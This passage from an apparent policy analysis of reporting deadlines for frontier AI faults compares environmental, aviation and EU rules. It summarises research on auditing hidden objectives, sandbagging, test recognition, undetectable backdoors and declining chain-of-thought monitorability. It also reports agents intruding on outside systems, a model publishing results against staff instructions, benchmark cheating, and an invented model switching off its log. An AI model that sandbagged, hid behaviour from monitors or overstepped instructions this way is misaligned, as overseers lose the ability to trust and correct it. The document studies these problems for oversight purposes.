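The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered a similar waiver since 1995 under its Audit Policy. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days of discovery and corrects it can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. If the company found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, EPA can reduce that part by 75%. EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The 21 days start when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred.

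By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, according to EPA. They may already have known about many of these violations, so the disclosures don't prove that they searched harder.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, built a dataset of disclosures under the policy and found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. Both findings fit Kaplow and Shavell's condition, since enforcement raises the expected penalty for staying silent and immunity lowers the penalty for confessing. But regulators don't choose their targets at random, and facilities that attract enforcement may simply have more to disclose.

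*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, examined what happened next. Regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and those facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that disclosure was often a sign of real effort and not just a way of avoiding inspections. But companies that were already improving may have been the most willing to disclose, so the policy may not have caused the improvement.

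Pfaff and Sanchirico, however, concluded in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the typical violation disclosed under the policy was relatively minor compared with those EPA found through its ordinary enforcement. A company has reason to report missing paperwork and keep quiet about a serious leak. AI developers could similarly report many small breaches of permissions and not look very hard for large ones.

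By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had gone further than EPA and made companies' environmental audit reports privileged in some form, which limited their use as evidence. Arlen and Kraakman thought these privileges didn't give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. A privilege reduces the legal risk of finding a problem, but doesn't penalise a company for never running an audit.

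The policy's results probably depend on conditions that frontier AI lacks. Environmental inspectors can visit a factory and compare its emissions with a written limit, so a company that doesn't report a violation runs a real risk of being caught. Nobody routinely inspects AI developers' logs, and the states' fines are so small that a promise to waive them would give developers little incentive. Because there are few developers, a regulator could afford to inspect every one each year, but comparing half a dozen companies is unlikely to reveal whether a similar policy works.

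A legislature that copied the Audit Policy would also have to change one of its conditions. EPA doesn't give relief for violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. If the law required developers to search for faults, that condition would deny relief for most of the faults they found, because they would find them in compulsory reviews.

### Protected reporting in aviation

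Aviation authorities have mostly tried to make reporting safer for individuals. In the United States, pilots and others can send reports to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that involved no crime or accident. To qualify, a pilot must send the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot became aware of it or *should have been aware* of it. This is a constructive-knowledge clock, but a pilot who misses the deadline loses only the protection.

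A Danish law passed in 2001 required air traffic controllers and pilots to report certain incidents, and protected them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours and there was no accident, sabotage or substance abuse. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), reports to the Danish air traffic control provider rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. There was no comparison group, but dangerous incidents can't plausibly have become 60 times more common in a year, so most of the increase must have come from people becoming more willing to report.

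Those controllers already knew what had happened, so the Danish figures are good evidence that protection makes people report what they have seen, but hardly any evidence that it makes a company search for what it hasn't noticed. At an AI developer, this kind of protection might help with a case like OpenAI's escape, which staff noticed weeks before the company as a whole responded. It wouldn't help with a break-in recorded in a log that nobody had read. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of an incident would often identify the company.

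Under a separate programme for companies, the FAA usually forgoes a fine if an airline promptly discloses a violation before the agency discovers it, and then fixes the cause. Southwest Airlines used the programme in March 2007, after finding that it had missed compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. The planes had made 59,791 flights since the inspections were due. They made another 1,451 after the disclosure, and Southwest later found cracks in six of the planes. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and the airline settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

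The FAA could establish the missed inspections from maintenance records alone. The settlement was also more than twice the maximum fine for a single violation under any of the state AI laws. The case supports giving developers relief only if they stop the affected activity until they have fixed the problem. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company restarted its cybersecurity tests in July.

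## How often testers find hidden faults in learned models

A penalty for failing to discover a fault makes sense only if a proper search would have found it. The cost illustration mostly assumed that a search succeeds. For real models, the best evidence comes from *planted faults*, which researchers put into a model on purpose to measure how often testers find them. Because the researchers know what the faults are, they can count misses and false alarms, which nobody can do when a model's faults are unknown.

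### Searching without knowing what to look for

In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to work out what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model with a hidden goal of getting high scores in ways its designers hadn't intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. That is encouraging, but teams in such a game have good reason to expect a fault, which a developer testing its own model may lack.

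Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports how well AI agents played the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it often lost because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Winning depended on tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data, which an outside auditor would have only if the developer provided them. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

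Anthropic also tried two easier kinds of search. One agent received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts to pick out the real problems.

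The 13% and the 88% come from different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is a reason for caution about expert evidence under a constructive-knowledge clock. After an incident, an expert knows what the fault was and can design a test that reveals it, much like the agent that received a description. In March, the invented developer's staff would have had to find the same fault among everything a model might do wrong.

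### A larger set of planted faults

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, four versions for each of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them all to deny the behaviour. An AI investigator questioned each model, then submitted up to ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had, or faced | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% |
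| Chat and the most effective extra tool, all models | 58.0% |
| The easiest version of the models, averaged over tools | 51.3% |
| The hardest version of the models, averaged over tools | 22.2% |

On the hardest version, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The success rate also does not reflect false alarms, because an investigator could make nine wrong guesses out of ten and still succeed, while a developer would have to follow up all ten.

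The averages hide large differences between behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found some behaviours, such as flattery, in nearly every response. With chat alone, the investigator noticed in 60 of 64 runs that a model was withholding information to protect animals, but in only 17 of 64 that a model was agreeing with users' mistakes. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this without a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. With the tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Whether a diligent developer would have found that fault therefore depends almost entirely on whether such developers were using that tool.

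The investigator also missed faults when it had evidence of them. It received summaries showing that one model grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, but misidentified this as a tendency to please the user. *Detector recall* is the share of real faults that a test or monitor recognises when it encounters them. If recall is low, a search can turn up a fault that then goes unrecognised. Another tool lowered the success rate to 22.3% by getting models to report faults they didn't have.

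These percentages don't apply directly to a frontier developer. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and skilled people or a stronger model would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely in training. But models aren't usually trained to deny ordinary faults, which could make those faults easier to find.

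### Looking for deliberate underperformance

A model is *sandbagging* if it hides what it can do, for instance by doing badly on purpose on a test of dangerous skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners in which one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose and three were harmless, though some of the harmless ones had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

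A second team of three or four people had the weights and test transcripts and could change any input. The team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could also train them. It then stated how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
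| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the team strongly suspected four models and was right about one of them. The only model it considered fit for release was Cedar, which was sandbagging. With training, it correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and cleared Maple, but it wrongly stopped suspecting Oak. It therefore classified two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each.

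Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Some harmless models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Yew or on the hacking test that Oak was failing. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have corrected both mistakes.

Most people would consider a developer that spent 240 person-hours testing five models in this way reasonably diligent, but it would still have missed Oak. If developers had to report sandbagging whenever they reasonably believed it was present, this developer might also have reported two harmless models. Because training can remove sandbagging without revealing whether there was any, a developer could routinely fix this fault and never discover anything to report.

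The exercise was deliberately hard. Skilled people had prepared the models to fool the testers, which is closer to sabotage than to an accidental fault. In an earlier trial with simpler models, testers mostly succeeded by ordinary questioning and reading transcripts, although they missed one sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues don't claim a general detection rate from ten models and one team of testers.

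### Faults too rare for the test set

Even a tester who recognises every failure they see will miss those that don't occur during the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send deployed models billions a day. If one query in ten million causes a failure, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, but a service that handles a billion queries a day will produce about 100 failures in that time.

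Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from a small test. A query that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one if somebody asked it a million times, and a pass-or-fail test ignores that information. Their method works as follows:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest values of *p*.
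3. Fit a straight line relating −log(−log *p*) to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend it to the number expected in real use.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log *p* for the riskiest query by the same proportion, where *p* is the probability of a dangerous answer. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a dangerous answer one time in 10^6, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so one time in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will produce a dangerous answer about one time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60.

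In tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all their settings the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use and that the tester has already named the behaviour, so it wouldn't help with a fault nobody has thought of.

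A developer that made such a forecast would have no incident to report until the failure happened. But afterwards it would struggle to argue that it had no reason to monitor for the failure.

### Models that recognise a test

A developer also learns less from a test if the model behaves differently during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The researchers showed each model transcripts of both kinds, 746 in the full set, and asked it to classify them. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each scored highest in their family. All three now have successors,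 so today's models may well score higher.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, and they didn't measure whether noticing changed its behaviour. They cite experiments by others in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed how safely it behaved. Its behaviour could become safer or less safe, since a model might behave well because somebody is watching or badly because it infers that nothing in the test is real.

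The invented model might therefore have left its log on throughout a careful test in March and still switched it off in April. An expert who claims that a March test would have revealed the fault has to explain why the model wouldn't have recognised the test. A review of the April log avoids this problem because it covers what the model did during real work.

### What the backdoor theorem covers

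The most pessimistic result about testing is a mathematical proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In its example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly adds a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with the key get a loan approved by making tiny changes to an application. To anyone without the key, the classifier seems to work normally.

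Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, both of which assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient computer program:

- A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs can't efficiently find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.
- For certain simple kinds of model, including a type of network with one hidden layer, no efficient test can detect the backdoor even if the tester has the weights and the training data.

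The second result is more alarming because full access doesn't help. But the proof doesn't cover frontier language models, which have many layers and a much more complicated training process. More importantly, both results concern a trainer who hides the backdoor on purpose. They show that some faults can be undetectable, but not how common such faults are.

Ordinary training faults have no secret key. Inputs that activate the backdoor almost never occur by chance, but a behavior that earned good scores in training is likely to reappear in similar situations. For example, a model that has learned to switch off its log when a task goes badly will be given other tasks that go badly. Testers may still miss the behavior, but the theorem gives no reason to think they can't find it.

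A developer that planted the backdoor itself already knows about it. The theorem matters more if a rogue employee or contractor planted it. Under a rule like the FTC's, which doesn't count the knowledge of whoever committed the breach, the deadline wouldn't start running, and a deadline based on constructive knowledge might have no start date either. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't require detecting the backdoor, such as verifying the training process or adding random noise to inputs, though each has drawbacks.

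A recent preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), gives a more optimistic result for deliberate backdoors planted by attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko proves that someone with full access to the model, and as many labelled examples of what does and doesn't trigger the backdoor as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule behind it. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, whose full-access backdoors rely on tampering with the randomness in training. Because the result doesn't help anyone notice that a backdoor exists, it is more useful for an investigation after the first incidents than for a search before them.

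### Reviewing what a model has already done

Testers seem more likely to find misbehaviour in records of real use, because AI reviewers can read far more of them than people can. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) at OpenAI had models look for past conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and the code deleted whole rows of data. The fault was obvious only from the user's complaint.

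As a reviewer, GPT-5 outperformed the older models o3 and o1, catching more real problems without a matching rise in false alarms. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, hadn't been capable enough for this kind of auditing. A court would therefore have to avoid judging a 2024 review by what a 2026 reviewer could catch. The method also relies on a user's reactions, and an agent running an internal test on its own usually has no user.

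Other work has tested AI reviewers on agents, with good results on small samples. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), reviewers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that there was no cheating in any of 40 runs, and they detected the known cheating in five others. Their agreement on the 40 is reassuring only if they don't all miss the same kinds of cheating. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that a reviewer caught all 20 attacks in two simulated systems and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless runs. But one of its rules for flagging runs was much less dependable elsewhere, contributing eight detections and one false alarm on one set of runs, and two detections and five false alarms on another.

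If a method raises no false alarms in 20 runs, its true rate could still be above 10%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would produce a million false alarms per billion runs, and OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face incident covered billions of runs.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited, monitored internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, the model posted its results on a public website after staff had told it to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of a model's actions, since a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and everything they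 missed was of low severity.

OpenAI gave no detection rate, and replaying known cases can't reveal those that both the staff and the monitor missed. On 20 July, the day the company published this account, it traced the Hugging Face intrusion to agents running without its usual safeguards, which shows that good monitoring in one part of a company doesn't guarantee monitoring in another.

Many monitors also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A model that writes down a plan to break a rule is much easier to catch. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that monitoring the chain of thought was less reliable for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed safety report, which calls the decline "substantial". The evidence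 comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI says Astra generally respects safety boundaries better than Sol.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour is probably the main reason, but some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitors no longer notice. OpenAI wants auditing methods that look beyond the chain of thought. One option is to check action logs, which record a visit to a government website whatever the model wrote about it.

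### Sorting faults by how anyone could find them

The evidence suggests that faults can be roughly grouped by the kind of search that would reveal them. This matters more than how serious they are when deciding when the reporting deadline should start.

| How a developer could find the fault | Examples | Can a court fix a constructive discovery date? |
|---|---|---|
| By reviewing its logs | The Medicare access; the gap in the invented developer's log | Usually, if an ordinary review would have recognised it |
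| Only with a targeted test | Favouring one company's staff; the invented model's habit before it first switched off a log | Only if competent developers already used such a test |
| Not reliably with any present method | Skilfully hidden sandbagging; a backdoor that needs a secret key; misbehaviour that stops whenever the model recognises a test | Not before the fault shows itself in use |

Very rare faults can belong in any row. A forecast may reveal one if somebody has specified the behaviour in advance. Otherwise, the developer may have to wait for it to appear in the logs.

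The way to find a fault can also change over time. Finding the invented model's habit required a targeted test until 10 April, when the habit first left a gap in the log. Even a fault that no test could find may leave a clear record once the model acts on it. A court should therefore ask how anyone could have found the fault on the date the official proposes.

This division supports the narrower constructive-knowledge clock, which counts only what a diligent review of existing records would have revealed. Under a broader clock, courts would have to decide in hindsight which targeted tests a developer should have run. For the faults in the last row, any early discovery date would be fictional, and a penalty for missing it would fall on careful and careless developers alike.

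## Dangerous capabilities, which have no date of occurrence

An incident happens on a particular day, even if nobody notices it until later. A *dangerous capability*, such as the ability to break into well-defended computers, develops at some point in training and may never be used. It becomes visible only when somebody gives the model a suitable task and tools. *Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools and further training to bring out what a model can do.

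A reporting clock for capabilities has no event to start from. The nearest substitute is a test result, which depends on how testers elicit the capability as well as on the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's danger thresholds, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because elicitation techniques keep improving. Suppose a developer tests a model carefully in March and finds nothing alarming, and in November somebody publishes a tool that lets the same model hack into banks. An actual-knowledge clock would start when the developer heard about the tool. Under a constructive-knowledge clock, a court would have to decide when a competent developer would have built something similar.

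### The same model with different scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but it shows how much elicitation can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's Astra model with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, and ARC Prize published both results on the same day. If a law had required a report once a model scored 80%, only the adapter result would have started the reporting period.

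With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, far above its best result with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a developer could hardly cite cost as its reason for using the weaker set-up.

OpenAI had seen the same effect with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the model's low scores puzzled the company. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool. If the skill were a dangerous one, the standard of reasonable diligence would be easy to apply, because a competent developer would at least test a model with the settings its customers get.

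It is harder to say what a diligent developer should have concluded from METR's attempt to measure Sol's *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, so METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical law requiring a report at a time horizon of 50 hours.

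| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. From these, it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

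### Which result counts as discovery

A legislature could base the start of the deadline on the highest score anyone at the company has obtained. A single success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the tester used a poor set-up. Under this rule, a developer with Astra's two ARC scores would have discovered a 99.9% capability, and the 62.7% score would be irrelevant.

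But METR's highest figure was also well outside the range in which it trusts its tests. Finding a hidden answer key shows some skill at exploiting weaknesses, which matters if the law is about hacking, but it doesn't show that a model can finish a software project that would take a person 270 hours. Developers would therefore need to be able to reject invalid results. If they had to record the rejected result, the date and the reason, an inspector could at least check whether they had rejected it in good faith.

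An outside evaluator may also get the decisive result before the developer does. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential material, and says it didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. A law on capabilities should therefore start the developer's deadline when the evaluator tells any of the developer's employees about the result, and should let the evaluator report it to the authorities directly.

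### Starting the clock at a measured threshold

OpenAI's framework already contains something like a measured trigger. Before a release, the company runs automated tests and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" that it set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for more research.

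If a law started the clock when a score passed an indicative threshold, the date would be in the company's records. If the clock started when the committee decided, the company could delay the start by deliberating, as it can under the SEC's rule.

The score may not measure the capability the law is meant to cover. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. No single test covers all of this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws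 in V8, a widely used browser component. A statute that named ExploitBench would have started the clock on a suspect score, and because Astra had already scored 100%, the test couldn't show whether the next model was any better.

Whether a model is found to have crossed a threshold also depends on the test the developer chooses. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

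A report of a score should at least name the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. An official given only the percentages could easily make the same mistake.

### Starting when the developer can't rule it out

A law could instead require a report as soon as the developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI published such a finding on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. After several days of tests, it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold.

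A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 9 August if the clock started at the first conclusion, or by 4 September if it started at the designation. A 15-day deadline would have moved those dates to 21 August and 16 September. OpenAI was already planning to release Astra soon when it made the designation, so customers might have had the model before the 16 September deadline.

The designation is also a less definite starting date than it looks. Between the two announcements, OpenAI's experts watched Astra build an attack that took over a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it. If the reporting period began when any employee knew of the capability, it might have started that day, but OpenAI hasn't published the date.

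OpenAI thought that failing to rule out a dangerous capability in Astra was a strong enough finding to justify burdensome precautions. It immediately paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools while it still described the evidence as preliminary. Sending a report to an official takes much less effort, which is a reason to doubt the objection that such a finding is too weak to justify one.

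If the reporting period starts when a developer concludes that it can't rule out a dangerous capability, a developer can avoid reporting by not testing. The law could instead require a report unless the developer has ruled out the capability by a fixed date, such as 30 days after the main training run. A developer that hadn't tested would then have to report.

This version would produce many reports about harmless models, though only a few companies would send them. It would also need a standard of proof, because nobody can rule out a capability with certainty. METR's assessment of Sol suggests that a reasonable standard could combine several kinds of evidence. But some of METR's evidence came from OpenAI, and a developer trying to avoid reporting would have a reason to share only reassuring results.

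### Counting computation instead

The EU can require its earliest notice based on training compute, without a capability test. The AI Act puts extra safety duties on providers of models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the capability requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met".

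Because the wording is "is met", the two weeks can start when the total passes 10^25, whether or not anybody at the company has noticed. That would be unfair for a hidden fault, but a developer can calculate how much computation it has used. In practice the two weeks should start earlier, when the company knows that it will cross the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total before a large training run begins, because companies plan and allocate computing power in advance. They should notify the Commission if the estimate passes the threshold. Otherwise they should keep tracking the total as training continues.

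Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to train a model on 10,000 chips for 40 days, starting on 20 March. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the planned total is

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 40 × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25.

The notice is due by 15 March, five days before training begins. The run passes 10^25 operations on 17 April, 33 days after that deadline. A court would never have to decide what a diligent tester would have found, because the reporting period starts before there is a model to test.

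The provider can argue in its notice that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to support that claim with evidence, which can include actual or forecast test results. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. This order seems sensible because disagreements about harnesses and cheating can take months, and the Commission already knows about the model when they start.

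The threshold's drawback is inaccuracy, since some models that pass it won't be especially dangerous. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. A dangerous model can also stay below the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can designate such a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel. Somebody still has to notice the model first.

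Computation is also a poor measure of the capabilities a model gains after its main training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledges that later fine-tuning can greatly increase a model's capabilities, but still recommends counting only the main run, because that fits the known relationship between scale and capability. The Commission's guidelines treat any later changes the provider makes as part of the same model's life, so if a model learned to hack during later training, its provider would have to reassess the risks but wouldn't owe a second notice under Article 52. A better harness can also raise a model's score without further training.

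Even estimating how much computation a model used can be difficult. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the problems of making this estimate for complex designs and of verifying training runs that a company hasn't declared. These problems are narrower than deciding what a competent tester would have discovered, but a regulator would still need technical staff to deal with them.

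### What was proposed and what became law

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers send governments, other developers and independent experts any evidence that a model could deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or help to develop weapons. Only governments would also receive details of current and planned training runs. To discourage free-riding, a developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a related system in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), in which a government coordinator would pass such reports to the people best placed to prepare defences.

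The United States previously had part of such a system. As Kolt and colleagues describe, an executive order by President Biden required developers to tell the federal government about training, the ownership of model weights and the results of safety tests. It initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on genetic data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That month, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggested that companies could share a training run's expected dates and computation before it began, which is close to what the EU now requires.

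The present rules give authorities some information about capabilities, but mostly on dates that have nothing to do with their discovery:

| Rule | What the authority learns | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | That a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations | The crossing, or knowledge that it will happen |
| EU code of practice | The developer's assessment of the model's risks | The model's release |
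| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and other information about compliance | The deadline in the Commission's request |
| California and New York | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | A regular schedule, normally every three months |

A capability that nobody has used doesn't count as a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois. California's computation threshold only determines which developers its law covers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists this threshold among several laws and bills that tie their requirements to cost or computation. The proposed FRONTIER Act would add federal summaries like California's.

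Under Article 91, the deadline runs from the regulator's letter, so it doesn't depend on when someone discovers the capability. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August 2026, less than a month after the power took effect. But officials have to know what to ask, and they may not get access to a model until after its launch. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Astra about a week after the model launched, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*.

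The European rules may also barely cover capabilities that a developer finds before release. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. The official presumably didn't mean the Article 52 notice, which can fall due before training starts. But that notice gives only the size of the training run, so the Commission wouldn't have learned from it that Astra could break into a well-defended browser.

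OpenAI also didn't have to report its finding about Astra to California as an incident. The state might have learned of it from the next summary of internal-use risks, up to three months later. OpenAI published the finding the next morning, but its framework commits it to publishing test results only for major deployments, so it could have waited until the launch.

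## How reasonable diligence could be measured

A constructive-knowledge clock and a search duty both require someone to judge whether a developer looked hard enough. The legal test, which is the care expected of a competent developer in the same position, does not specify anything an inspector can count. The inspector could compare the developer with its competitors, add up the effort it put into searching, or calculate how likely its search was to find the fault. The inspector could also use *replay*, which means running a tool that was available at the time over the stored logs to find the first day it would have raised an alarm.

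### What other developers do

Courts are used to comparing a company with its competitors, which works well in an industry with many similar firms. It is harder with frontier developers because there are only a handful and they keep much of their monitoring secret. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, so a developer that matched those three companies' practices that spring would have been just as unprepared.

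American courts don't have to treat an industry's usual practice as reasonable care. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, on which the crew would have heard a weather warning, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could likewise fault an AI developer for not using a log monitor, even if only one other developer uses it.

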